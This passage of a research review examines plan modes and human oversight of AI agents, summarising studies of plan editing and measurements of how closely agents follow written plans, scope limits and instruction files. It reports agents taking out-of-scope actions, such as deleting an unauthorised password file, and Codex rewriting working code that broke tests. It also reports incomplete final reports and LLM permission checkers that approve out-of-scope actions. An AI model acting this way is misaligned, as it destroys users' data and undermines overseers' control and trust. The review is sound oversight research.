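| A step that the software will not carry out as written | Two currency exchanges under one main step | Only with knowledge of the software's rules |
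| A choice that the plan leaves open | Whether to subtract refunds or ignore them | Only if the plan goes into that much detail |
| A wrong choice during the work | Picking the wrong route through Japan | No |
| A guess about a missing fact | Estimating the price of a youth ticket | No |

The trip to Japan is the clearest case of a good plan that failed. In one step, the agent was supposed to show the user the possible routes and ask them to choose. When nobody checked its actions, the agent usually picked a route itself, and that route did not match the request. Even a careful reading of the plan would not have revealed this implementation drift.

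Such failures were common in that experiment, where 235 of the 717 runs with a top-graded plan gave a wrong result. In 49 per cent of these failures the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong, in another 49 per cent it failed to produce a valid action at some step, and in the rest it chose the wrong action. The overall failure rate is a poor guide to current agents, because the experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was much weaker at using tools than they are. The rate also depends heavily on one task. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, about 108 of the roughly 125 failures with a correct plan came from the trip to Japan.

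Checking each action gave people a chance to catch the wrong route, and correct results rose from 6 to 23 per cent. More than three-quarters of the trips still went wrong, so people can miss a visible fault during execution as easily as one in a plan. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that many of an agent's assumptions arise at moments nobody can predict during planning. They suggest that the agent should interrupt the user only about important assumptions, since asking about every one would bring back the constant requests that lead to approval fatigue.

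## Experiments comparing ways to show and edit a plan

If people overlook faults in plans, a better display or better editing tools might help. Several research teams have tested this by varying what people can see of a plan and how they can edit it. People usually felt more in control when they had a richer plan, but the finished work rarely improved measurably.

### A hidden, visible or editable plan

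In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people to instruct a pair of robot arms to set a table, prepare a snack or clear a table. Each person did one task with three versions of the software, in varying order. In every version, they typed an instruction, a language model wrote a plan, and they could watch a simulation before the real robot moved.

One version hid the plan, so people could change it only by rewriting their instruction. Another listed the main steps, such as picking up a cup and placing it somewhere. The full version also let people open each step to see the smaller movements inside it, replay them one at a time, and change their order or details, such as the exact position of a bowl.

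People rated their control at 3.50 out of 5 with the editable plan and 3.15 with the hidden one, and they found the system more transparent with the editable plan. They revised the editable plan 6.9 times on average, compared with 3.8 times for the visible plan and 3.7 for the hidden one. But the robot's task results, scored from 0 to 3, showed no significant difference between the versions.

The results don't quite support Schroder and colleagues' conclusion that people need both to see the plan and to interact with it. They base this on the finding that the visible plan alone was not significantly better than the hidden one. But it was not significantly worse than the editable one either, so its true effect could be close to that of either version. The editable version also added detail and step-by-step replay, so we can't tell from the study whether editing, detail or replay made people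 feel more in control.

The editable plan also made the work feel harder than the visible plan did, scoring 37.9 versus 29.9 on a standard workload questionnaire. The increase was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest task. This fits the vendors' advice to skip the plan for small changes.

### When people say what they want

A plan mode usually does more than display a plan, and its other features may matter more. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a plan mode for spreadsheets with 24 regular spreadsheet users. Each person did one task in plan mode and a similar one with an agent that started work immediately. Some built a budget and a schedule, while others used large tables of data to choose a holiday and a film.

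Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In plan mode, the agent first asked about anything unclear and then wrote a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. The user could edit the plan, ask for changes, or run only the first few steps. Whenever a user stated a new requirement, such as an expense category or a price limit, the researchers recorded what led the user to state it.

| When people first stated a requirement | Plan mode | Direct action |
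|---|---|---|
| Without any prompting from the agent | 46% | 64% |
| In answer to the agent's question | 37% | 1% |
| After seeing the plan | 7% | – |
| After seeing changes to the spreadsheet | 10% | 35% |

People stated about as many different requirements in plan mode (6.5 on average) as without it (6.4). In plan mode, however, they stated more of them before the agent touched the spreadsheet, mainly because the agent asked questions. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, while seeing the plan led to fewer than one new requirement for every two people. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only two edited its text directly. An agent that asked the same questions but never showed a plan might have done nearly as well, but the study didn't test this.

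The finished spreadsheets had similar contents, and people were about equally satisfied with them. Plan mode took slightly longer (10.4 minutes compared with 8.8), although the agent generated about a third fewer tokens. Kumar and colleagues compared features such as expense categories and charts but didn't check whether the formulas were right, so they may have missed an effect of plan mode on the number of errors.

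One would also expect similar results when mistakes are easy to fix. Someone who wants a different chart can ask for it before or after the agent draws the first one. But in the cloud storage example, a manager who first mentions the invoices after seeing the result has already lost them. Getting people to state requirements earlier probably helps more with irreversible work than this experiment could show.

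Most participants preferred plan mode, especially for building a spreadsheet from scratch. The nine who stated many requirements at the start of both tasks enjoyed direct action more, perhaps because fewer requirements remained for the agent to ask about. The preference for plan mode was clear when participants had to choose between the tools, but when they described each spreadsheet separately, their answers were nearly identical.

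### Whether more requests lead to better plans or code

Plans for software are often longer and more technical. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or simply approved them. The team then built Waypoint, a code-editor extension that turns an agent's plan into a structured document. It shows the assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria, and collapses details that mainly the agent needs. Readers can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a criterion.

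Sixteen people with software experience each planned two new features for Karakeep, a bookmark manager whose code none of them knew. They used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. They could revise each plan until they were ready to approve it.

Fourteen of the 16 participants spent longer reviewing and revising with Waypoint than with the ordinary plan mode. The average rose from 8.2 to 18.0 minutes, including the time the agent took to revise. Participants started 21 rounds of revision in each condition but raised more points with Waypoint. The researchers counted 83 separate interventions in the feedback with Waypoint and 54 without it.

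| Purpose of the intervention | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Correct or add required behaviour | 15 | 7 |
| Constrain how the agent writes the code | 6 | 7 |
| Ask for clarification | 17 | 11 |
| Ask for more detail | 8 | 3 |
| Change the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Steer the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Endorse part of the plan | 8 | 0 |

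Requests about tests, behaviour and code matter most, because they can change the software or how somebody checks it. The number of these requests rose from 20 to 41, but people also spent about twice as long on the plan, so they made one roughly every seven minutes in both conditions. Waypoint may have given them a reason to keep reading, but it did not help them find things to change faster. The researchers recorded no intervention in seven of the 32 sessions.

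The study did not independently score the plans' quality, so it is unclear whether the extra requests improved them. Participants rated their Waypoint plans as more complete, but not significantly more correct. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan on its own (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38), but they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. The quiz had only three questions, so it could easily have missed a gain in understanding. However, the new format may have raised participants' confidence without improving their understanding, merely by looking more thorough.

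The researchers then had agents implement all 32 approved plans and tested the required features. Every implementation passed every test, and so did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. The tests were therefore too easy to show whether reviewing a plan helped. They also didn't cover the user interface. In one case from the ordinary plan mode, the work passed even though the agent stopped before making the planned changes to the web and mobile apps.

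Felder and colleagues also traced 51 requests from the approved plans into the finished work. Agents had carried out 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan mode. Six of the seven failures in the ordinary mode concerned planned tests, final checks or delivering the work in small increments. Waypoint instructs the implementing agent to run each check and record the evidence, which may explain the gap better than anything people did during the review. Implementations with Waypoint added more test cases (an average of 7.6, against 3.3), but took 45 per cent longer and cost 26 per cent more.

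### Repairing plans with known faults

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing tools help people fix plans with known faults. Thirteen people from an industrial research lab each answered eight questions, such as how far apart two basketball players were born. Every question came with a plan that could contain errors, drawn as boxes joined by arrows. Participants repaired the plan, ran it and gave an answer.

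For four questions, they could edit single boxes and arrows by hand or send a message asking a language model to revise the whole plan. For the other four, they used the team's own system, AMBIPOM, which also let them request a rewrite of only a selected part of the plan and merge or split steps automatically.

The published averages imply that participants answered 33 of 52 questions correctly with the extra tools and 37 of 52 without them, although the researchers had expected the tools to produce better plans. Participants took just over eight minutes per question either way, but the tools reduced mental effort from 4.4 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

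A gap of four answers may be due to chance, but the quality of the plans is more informative. The researchers gave each finished plan one point for each of three essential steps. The averages, 2.81 with the extra tools and 2.90 without, imply that people left out about 15 essential steps across all 104 plans. They gave 34 wrong answers, so at least 19 of those must have come from plans with all three steps. These errors had other causes, such as a search returning the wrong fact, and better editing of the steps alone could not have prevented them.

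Sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes. Participants often inspected intermediate results or recalculated figures early in a session, but later they tended to accept answers that looked plausible. Having many editing features may not help someone much once they have stopped checking.

The team also tested how well a language model applies a correction. They broke good plans to create 1,150 test cases, gave the model an instruction for each repair, and compared several ways of making the repairs. For arithmetic problems, they also ran the repaired plans. The table gives the share that produced the right answer, counting only repairs that the software could fit back into the plan.

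| How the language model made the repair | Adding a missing step | Correcting a step's wording | Average over five kinds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the whole plan | 86% | 86% | 84% |
| Rewrote only the selected part | 13% | 90% | 55% |
| Rewrote the selected part with the whole plan in view | 38% | 88% | 66% |
| Listed individual edits for software to apply | 27% | 91% | 55% |

The restricted methods worked well for rewording one step and left the rest of the plan alone, in line with the smallest-change principle from the theory of lenses. But adding a step often requires changing a later step to use its result. The restricted methods usually failed to make that change, which could leave a plan whose steps no longer fit together.

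Faults of this kind are becoming rarer. When He and colleagues had language models write plans for 200 questions, 67 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's plans were faulty or unreadable to the software, compared with 28 of GPT-4o-mini's and 5 of GPT-5-mini's. People who edit plans from newer models will therefore mostly be editing sound ones, and in the experiment with everyday tasks, editing made such plans slightly worse. These counts don't measure how often models misunderstand what someone wants, because each question was clear.

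### Simulated users, real users and experts

Magentic-UI's developers tested their case for joint planning partly with a simulated user, a language model playing the part of a person. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions may require browsing, reading files or writing code. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, answered 30.3 per cent correctly on its own. It answered 42.6 per cent correctly with a simulated user that ran on a stronger language model, and 51.9 per cent with one that ran on GPT-4o but had notes on each question.

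These gains are weak evidence for editing plans, because the simulated user could not only comment on the plan but also help during the work and supply the final answer if the agent gave none. The user with notes supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of tasks, which could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 points gained. Its notes included a human-written solution that often contained the answer, and a real user who already had such a solution would have little need for the agent. The developers did not report a run in which the simulated user helped only with the plan.

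The same team also watched 12 real people use Magentic-UI for about an hour, with three tasks running at once. Seven edited plans to add their own preferences, which supports the argument that people have something to contribute. Four said the agent followed its plans faithfully, but three found that it hadn't incorporated their changes. One participant noticed that the agent was getting aquarium prices from an unofficial website but trusted the answer anyway. Everyone used the same version, so the study can't show whether the editable plan improved the results.

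People can also correct a plan after work has started. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. On its own, the agent failed to complete 26 of 38 difficult tasks. When it tried those 26 again with expert guidance, it completed 17 fully and another six partly, with an average of about two interventions per task. Some might have succeeded on a second attempt without help, so the interventions may not account for all of the improvement. Experts who are watching for trouble are also more likely to catch it than users who have gone to do something else.

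### How much the studies can show

The five studies in the table had 100 participants in total, less than half the number in the earlier experiment on trust in agents' plans.

| Study | Participants | What people reported | Quality of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroder and colleagues | 35 | More control with an editable plan than with a hidden one | No significant difference |
| Kumar and colleagues | 24 | Preference for plan mode | Similar contents, correctness not scored |
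| Felder and colleagues | 16 | More control and readiness to proceed with Waypoint | All passed the tests of required features |
| He and colleagues | 13 | Less mental effort with the extra tools | 33 correct answers with the extra tools, 37 without |
| Magentic-UI's developers | 12 | Mostly found the system easy to use | No comparison |

Small studies often miss moderate effects. When each of n people tries two versions, the difference must be at least about 2.8/√n standard deviations for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That is 0.7 for 16 people and nearly 0.5 for 35. A finding of "no significant difference" in these studies therefore doesn't mean that a display has no effect on the work.

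The choice of measures is a bigger problem. Participants answered many questions about control, effort, trust and enjoyment, but no study reported what share of a plan's faults they caught with each display. The study of faulty plans came closest, by scoring the repaired plans and the answers. People may refuse to use a tool if they don't feel in control, but that feeling is useful for oversight only if they also stop more of the agent's mistakes.

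All five teams tested tools they had built themselves, and Microsoft has since released a plan mode in Excel based on the spreadsheet prototype. Because the teams had good reason to want their tools to do well, the favourable ratings are less persuasive and the disappointing results more so. Most participants were new to the tool, so they may have read its plans more attentively than they would after a month of routine use.

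### Design choices in a plan editor

None of the studies changed one editing feature at a time, so they offer clues about design rather than firm rules.

When people can either edit a plan or tell the agent what to change, they mostly tell the agent. Waypoint's users wrote 56 comments on particular passages and made two direct edits. Direct editing suits exact values. One person instructing a robot found it much easier to enter an object's position than to describe it. AMBIPOM's users felt that editing by hand matched their intentions better than sending messages, but none of them chose it as their favourite method overall.

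The two methods also fail in different ways. A comment passes through a language model, which may misinterpret it or change something else. A direct edit changes only what the person typed. If the manager removes exports-old from the list of folders to delete, but a later step closes the storage account that contains it, the edited plan would still destroy the invoices. Waypoint reduces this risk by having the agent update the rest of the plan to match a direct edit when the user sends the plan back, but the user then has to check the agent's revision.

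The tools also differed in how much detail they showed. The spreadsheet plan left out technical details, Waypoint collapsed them, and the robot software let people open each step. Collapsing details keeps a plan short but may hide a decisive one. One practitioner in the Waypoint interviews said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

Waypoint also marks how well the agent can support each assumption. The agent has to cite evidence in the code, name an outside source, name a check that will test the assumption later, or state that it has no support. In the cloud storage example, "nobody has opened exports-old in two years" would have evidence behind it, but "nobody needs exports-old" would not. The labels would draw the manager's attention to the second claim, which is the one that matters. But the agent assigns the labels itself, so when it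 is confidently wrong, it could label a false assumption as supported.

After a revision, readers need to see what changed, especially if the language model rewrote the whole plan. In the repair tests, rewriting the whole plan altered up to about 3 per cent of the steps that should have stayed the same. At 2 per cent, a 20-step plan would average 0.4 unrequested changes per revision, or two after five revisions. Someone who rereads only the step they commented on would miss them. Waypoint highlights edits, records how the agent handled each comment and keeps earlier versions. One AMBIPOM user asked for a visual comparison of versions, and three people in the Magentic-UI study wanted changes to be easier to see.

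Editing during the work helps with problems nobody could have foreseen. In the spreadsheet study, six of the 24 participants ran only part of the plan before continuing, which gave them partial results to judge. Venkatesan and colleagues' system rewrites only the remaining steps and keeps a record of completed ones, so a correction doesn't force the agent to start again. Four people in the Magentic-UI study wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there. Rerunning works for a web search, but not after the agent has deleted a folder, unless a backup exists.

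Designers must also decide when a plan that changes during the work needs fresh approval. Magentic-UI prompted users to approve a new plan even when they had requested the change, and three participants found this excessive. Felder and colleagues suggest asking again when the scope, assumptions or evidence behind the approved plan change. Under that rule, the agent could reorder its searches without asking but would need approval before adding another folder to the deletion list.

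## Measurements of whether agents follow a plan given as text

In the cloud storage example, the 80 per cent probability that the agent would keep to the manager's corrected plan was invented. Researchers can measure this probability for an advisory plan by giving an agent the plan as text and comparing it with a log of what the agent did. Their results range from about 20 to 100 per cent, mostly because they count different things as following a plan.

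### Scoring a run against a plan

The largest study, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 21,120 trajectories, or recorded runs, of the open-source coding agent SWE-agent. The agent ran on four language models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral's Devstral-small. The main experiments used 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in GitHub projects.

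SWE-agent's standard instructions include a plan with four phases:

- *Navigate:* find and read the relevant files.
- *Reproduce:* write a test that fails because of the bug.
- *Patch:* edit the program's code.
- *Validate:* run new tests on the edited code.

Nothing outside the language model made the agent follow this plan. A program labelled each action in the log as belonging to a phase or as outside the plan. Running the project's existing tests, for example, was outside the plan. Two researchers also labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's.

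Let Φ be the set of planned phases, m the number of them, and O the set of phases that appear in the run. Liu and colleagues calculate three scores:

- **Coverage** (plan phase compliance) = |Φ ∩ O| / |Φ|, the share of planned phases that appear at least once.
- **Order** (plan order compliance) = LIS(i₁, …, i_m) / m, where i_k is the step at which the k-th planned phase first appears. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, so it counts how many phases first appear in the planned order.
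- **Fidelity** (plan phase fidelity) = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ O|, which falls when the agent does kinds of work that are not in the plan.

The overall score is their geometric mean:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

In one of the paper's examples, the agent spent its first four steps writing and running tests before it looked for the relevant files. The phases navigate, reproduce, patch and validate first appeared at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, so the order score is 3/4. The coverage score is 1 because all four phases appear. In another example, the agent navigated for three steps, edited the code at step 4 and submitted its work. It skipped reproduce and validate, so its coverage score is 2/4. Neither run fixed the bug.

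If neither agent did anything outside the plan, the overall scores are (1 × 3/4 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91 and (1/2 × 1/2 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63. The second agent's order score is also 1/2 because the formula divides by all four planned phases even when two are missing, so a skipped phase lowers the overall score twice.

The scores can also overstate how well an agent followed the plan. An agent that goes through each phase once in the right order gets full marks for order and coverage, whatever it does afterwards. The labels record the type of action but not its target, so an edit to the wrong file still counts as patching. In the cloud storage example, deleting exports-old and deleting an empty folder would have the same label. The study therefore measures whether agents follow a general workflow, not whether they respect one exception that a user has written into a plan.

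### How closely four language models followed the plan

Compliance varied a lot between language models. The table shows average scores on tasks that the agent solved, in the setting where the researchers repeated the plan every five steps.

| Language model | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
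| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Devstral-small went through nearly every phase in order but also did work outside the plan. Its fidelity score was 0.80, which is what one extra kind of work per run would produce (4/5). The extra work was often running the project's existing tests, which is good practice, so a lower score doesn't always mean worse behaviour. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduce phase on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

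Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied with the plan significantly more on tasks they solved than on tasks they didn't. The other two models showed no significant difference, though GPT-5 mini complied slightly more on tasks it didn't solve. These correlations don't establish that compliance causes success, because task difficulty affects both. Comparing the same tasks under different plans is more informative, and the researchers tested eight settings.

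| Setting | Tasks solved, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | – |
| No plan | Fewer with all four language models, especially DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduce phase removed | Fewer with all four |
| Validate phase removed | Many fewer with GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Slightly fewer with GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a larger drop with DeepSeek-V3 |
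| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change, except with DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch moved before reproduce | 196 instead of 191 with DeepSeek-V3, moderately fewer with GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More with all four |

Having the standard plan helped on average. DeepSeek-R1 benefited most, although it followed the plan least, so a plan can apparently improve an agent's work even when the agent skips much of it.

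Even without a plan, Devstral-small mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated, and GPT-5 mini usually did everything except reproduce. They had probably learned this workflow in training, so some of their compliance with the standard plan was habit. An agent that complies out of habit may not follow a plan that a user has changed.

The researchers tested this directly by reordering the plan so that agents were told to patch the code before writing the reproducing test. Devstral-small kept writing the test first. Its average order score on solved tasks was 0.75, which is the score for all four phases in the old order. Writing the test first was arguably better than following the instruction, since a test that fails before the edit confirms that the bug exists. The other language models are harder to judge here because the program counts a new test as reproducing the bug only if it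 comes before the first edit. It could therefore score an agent that obeyed the new order as having skipped a phase.

Repeating the plan every five steps raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, although all four language models solved more tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents accumulate after it, and that reminders stopped agents from doing irrelevant work. Avoiding irrelevant work could help an agent solve more tasks even if it goes through the same phases as before.

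The team also tested whether the results held on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the language models were less likely to have seen in training. Compliance was 13 per cent lower on average. The DeepSeek agents in particular alternated between reading and editing files without ever validating their work. The size of the drop is uncertain because the agents solved few of the 266 Python tasks, and the researchers analysed only the 31 that at least one agent could solve under the standard plan.

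Chance also affected the results. When the researchers ran the standard plan three times, 19 to 42 per cent of tasks, depending on the language model, had different outcomes across runs. The main patterns remained when they left those tasks out.

### Whether a bad plan is worse than none

Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad, incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. The best evidence comes from a plan that left out only the reproduce phase. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote reproducing tests less often with this plan than with no plan, and it notably reduced the number of tasks they solved. Leaving the phase out of the plan seems to have led them to skip it.

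The claim does not hold for every language model and every bad plan. DeepSeek-V3 lost little without the validate phase and did slightly better with the phases in an odd order, although that gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for chance. Skipping a phase sometimes helped too. Without a plan, each language model solved 11 to 34 tasks that it hadn't solved with one. In the cases the researchers examined, the agent had followed the standard plan, written a faulty test to reproduce the problem, and then kept editing the code in vain to pass that test. After the researchers removed tasks with variable outcomes, only 4 to 16 tasks per language model were solved without a plan but not with one, and the agent may have remembered some of those solutions from training.

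DeepSeek-R1's collapse is poor evidence for the claim. Without the reproduce phase in the plan, it wrote malformed tool calls in 349 of the 497 tasks. The calls were plain text that SWE-agent could not execute, and the runs ended after repeated errors. It did the same in 413 tasks when the plan merely had an extra request to summarise the changes at the end. Asking for a summary does not make a plan bad, so the collapse shows that small changes to the instructions could break this model's use of tools.

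The study supports a narrower claim, that leaving a useful phase out of a plan can be worse than giving no plan if the agent would otherwise have done that phase by default. This matters for editable plans because, in the experiment with six everyday tasks, people deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them. If someone deletes "run the tests" because it seems too obvious to mention, the agent may not run them.

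The study is weaker evidence about how agents follow a plan that a user has corrected. The makers of SWE-agent wrote the standard plan, the researchers wrote the variations, and every task in a setting used the same plan. No user edited a plan to fit a particular task. The four language models tested are also much weaker than today's strongest models.

### Newer language models and longer jobs

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models on much longer jobs. Agents had to build browser games from scratch, which typically took around 700 to 1,100 tool calls. Each agent first wrote a plan, and a separate prompt then told it to carry out the approved plan. Afterwards, other agents reviewed a sample of its actions and judged whether each one followed the plan.

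On the largest tasks, reviewers found that every action they could judge in the sample from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the plan. GPT-6.1 Sol also stayed at 100 per cent for the first half of the work, then fell to 96.2 per cent in the third quarter and 91.4 per cent in the last. Nearly all its departures still served the goal, and they typically involved features approved after the agent wrote the plan. Bai and colleagues call this adaptation rather than drift, and recommend judging a long run against its current goal instead of its first plan. For users, this means that an approved plan can describe the work poorly by the end.

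These figures are much higher than those for SWE-agent, but they measure something different. Bai and colleagues measured the share of actions that fit the plan, so an agent that skipped half the plan could still score 100 per cent. They also sampled only about 8 per cent of actions, so they would miss a single disastrous deletion about 92 per cent of the time. Two language models reviewing whether actions served the goal agreed in 92.3 per cent of cases, but both could have made the same mistakes.

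Oota and colleagues, who compare text plans with plans that software enforces, used the strictest test and found the lowest rates. Agents working from a text plan preserved its declared structure in only 22 to 45 per cent of runs across three benchmarks, and they did so less often when the plan was longer. An agent can take almost every action in the spirit of its plan and still depart from the plan's structure at some point.

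The game study also recorded violations of rules about how to work. Some agents started writing code when the prompt told them only to plan, which a plan mode is meant to prevent. Such violations were rare overall but accounted for most of the lapses by Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The share of its actions that served the task as instructed was 96.1 per cent, or 99.3 per cent if these violations are excluded.

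Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied instruction files, which developers write to tell agents how to work on a project. They turned individual instructions into small programs that check whether a commit obeys them, and applied these to 6,541 commits by agents in 268 repositories. Agents complied more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and instructions they never followed. An average can therefore mislead. If an agent obeys 70 per cent of instructions in this way, any given instruction will probably work nearly always or not at all, rather than seven times in ten.

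### Written limits on what an agent may do

A plan lists what the agent should do but often leaves out what it must not do. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a written limit changes an agent's behaviour in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one scenario, similar to the cloud storage example, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and .env.old, an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. An agent that deletes .env.old completes the task but also destroys passwords that the user never authorised it to delete.

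The researchers wrote 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in a statement of what the user had authorised. They switched off Claude Code's permission checks, ran it with three language models, and counted the runs in which the agent took an out-of-scope action.

| Language model inside Claude Code | With the scope statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
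| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The statement made a large difference with all three. GLM-4.6 had no violations in 76 runs, but its true violation rate could still be as high as 4.8 per cent. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the researchers chose these scenarios by hand. In a larger set, with the wording, files and other details varied at random, the benefit for GLM-4.6 fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

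The software around the language model mattered even more than the choice of model. In 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7 per cent of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1 per cent inside OpenHands, an agent that asks before it continues.

A written scope also helps when another language model approves or blocks the agent's actions. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that these checkers approved most out-of-scope actions when they had only the user's original request. Adding a written scope reduced both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, but the checkers in commercial products still approved between 8 and 26 per cent of out-of-scope actions.

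These results suggest an easy way to improve editable plans. The instruction "Delete the stale folders" leaves the agent to work out which folders are stale. If the plan named the folders to delete and added "change nothing else", the manager could check its scope, but would still have to know that exports-old should not be on the list.

### Many constraints at once

A realistic plan contains many requirements, and an agent that usually meets each one may still rarely meet them all. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) added constraints to 358 coding tasks from real projects, such as editing files in only one folder, reproducing the bug before changing any code, or reporting the commands the agent ran. The benchmark has 2,836 single constraints and 600 relations between them, such as a requirement that one step come before another.

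Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, an open-source coding agent, had the best result. It met 70.1 per cent of single constraints and 63.7 per cent of relations, or 69.0 per cent of all requirements, but it met every requirement in only 19.0 per cent of tasks. Tasks had about 9.6 requirements on average, so if failures were spread at random, it would have met every requirement in only about 0.69^9.6 ≈ 3 per cent of tasks. The actual share was higher because its failures were concentrated in some tasks.

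The 19.0 per cent is a harsh measure for several reasons. A missing line in a report counts as much as a change that breaks other programs. An agent also fails if it breaks a less important constraint to meet a more important one, even when the instructions set that priority. Some constraints may have been impossible to meet. Five engineers checked the constraints in 50 tasks and judged 94 per cent of them feasible. If the impossible ones were spread at random, with about 7.9 single constraints per task, only 0.94^7.9 ≈ 61 per cent of tasks would be fully achievable. However, the language model that graded the runs tended to be more lenient than human graders.

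Agents did worst on ordering. On average, they satisfied 46.7 per cent of requirements to do one thing before another, compared with 58.1 per cent of requirements to do two things together and 64.0 per cent of requirements to prioritise one thing over another. The language model's grades also matched the human graders' less closely on ordering, so grading errors may explain some of the gap.

Among single constraints, agents did worst on reporting, meeting 41.0 per cent on average. Users who check an agent's final report against the approved plan need that report to be complete. Passing tests don't show that an agent met the requirements either. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 43.6 per cent of tasks, so in at least 43.6 − 19.0 = 24.6 per cent of all tasks it produced working code but broke at least one requirement.

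Zhu and colleagues also had a language model label the reasons for more than 20,000 failures. It attributed 38.2 per cent to the agent not noticing the constraint and 21.9 per cent to the agent prioritising something else. These labels are guesses based on the record, not observations of what happened inside the agent's language model. The harness clearly affected the results, since GPT-5.4 Mini met 58.5 per cent of all requirements in the coding agent OpenCode but only 30.8 per cent in Cline.

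### When agents follow text too closely

In other cases, agents cause problems by following outdated instructions. Instruction files go out of date much as specs do. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23.0 per cent of 356 repositories.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested how agents handle instruction files that conflict with the conventions in the working code. They built 40 small Python projects with such conflicts. In one, all the code recorded its messages with Python's logging tool, but an old line in the instruction file called for the simpler print command. They then asked Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, to add a feature to each project.

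The agents followed the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices, or 90.1 per cent, and the existing code in 4.2 per cent. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but nearly always followed the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs it changed working code to fit the file's conventions, and in 17 of those runs it broke the project's original tests.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the text reaches the language model. The harness delivers the instruction file as an instruction, while the code arrives as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train language models to give instructions priority over tool output, so that an attacker can't take control of an agent by hiding commands in a web page. The same training gives an outdated instruction priority over the code.

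The researchers then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The agents followed the code in 91.4 per cent of choices, and every test passed. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a clear sentence about which source to follow might work for other reasons. A more direct experiment would deliver the same sentence as tool output and see whether it still worked.

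The sentence is also the right fix only if the file is wrong, as it was in all 40 projects. It would fail if a developer had broken the convention by mistake, just as any fixed rule about which side to trust fails when the other side is right.

An approved plan could cause the same trouble if the harness presents it as an instruction. Suppose the manager mistakenly approves a plan with the line "exports-old contains nothing current, so delete it". The agent opens the folder and finds seven years of invoices. Claude Code's behaviour in the experiment suggests that an agent might delete the invoices anyway and mention them in its final report. A better plan would tell the agent to stop and ask if it finds that a reason in the plan is false.

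### How text can steer an agent without binding it

In Xu and Wu's experiment, one sentence reversed about nine in ten choices. Devstral-small, however, did not follow a plain instruction about the order of its work. Both results are possible because text in an agent's context changes how likely each action is without ruling any out. One sentence can change those probabilities greatly, but tendencies learned in training can outweigh it.

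Even rare departures add up over a job as long as building one of the games. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of departing from its plan at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one departure in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Most departures will be harmless, and some will be improvements, so how closely the agent needs to follow the plan depends on the step. Few people will mind if an agent writes tests out of the planned order 5 per cent of the time, but a 5 per cent chance that it departs from the plan by deleting the only copy of the invoices is far too high.

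Repeating the plan, stating its limits and specifying which source takes precedence all make the right action more likely and take little effort. None of them helps with choices the plan doesn't cover.

### Training agents to follow plans

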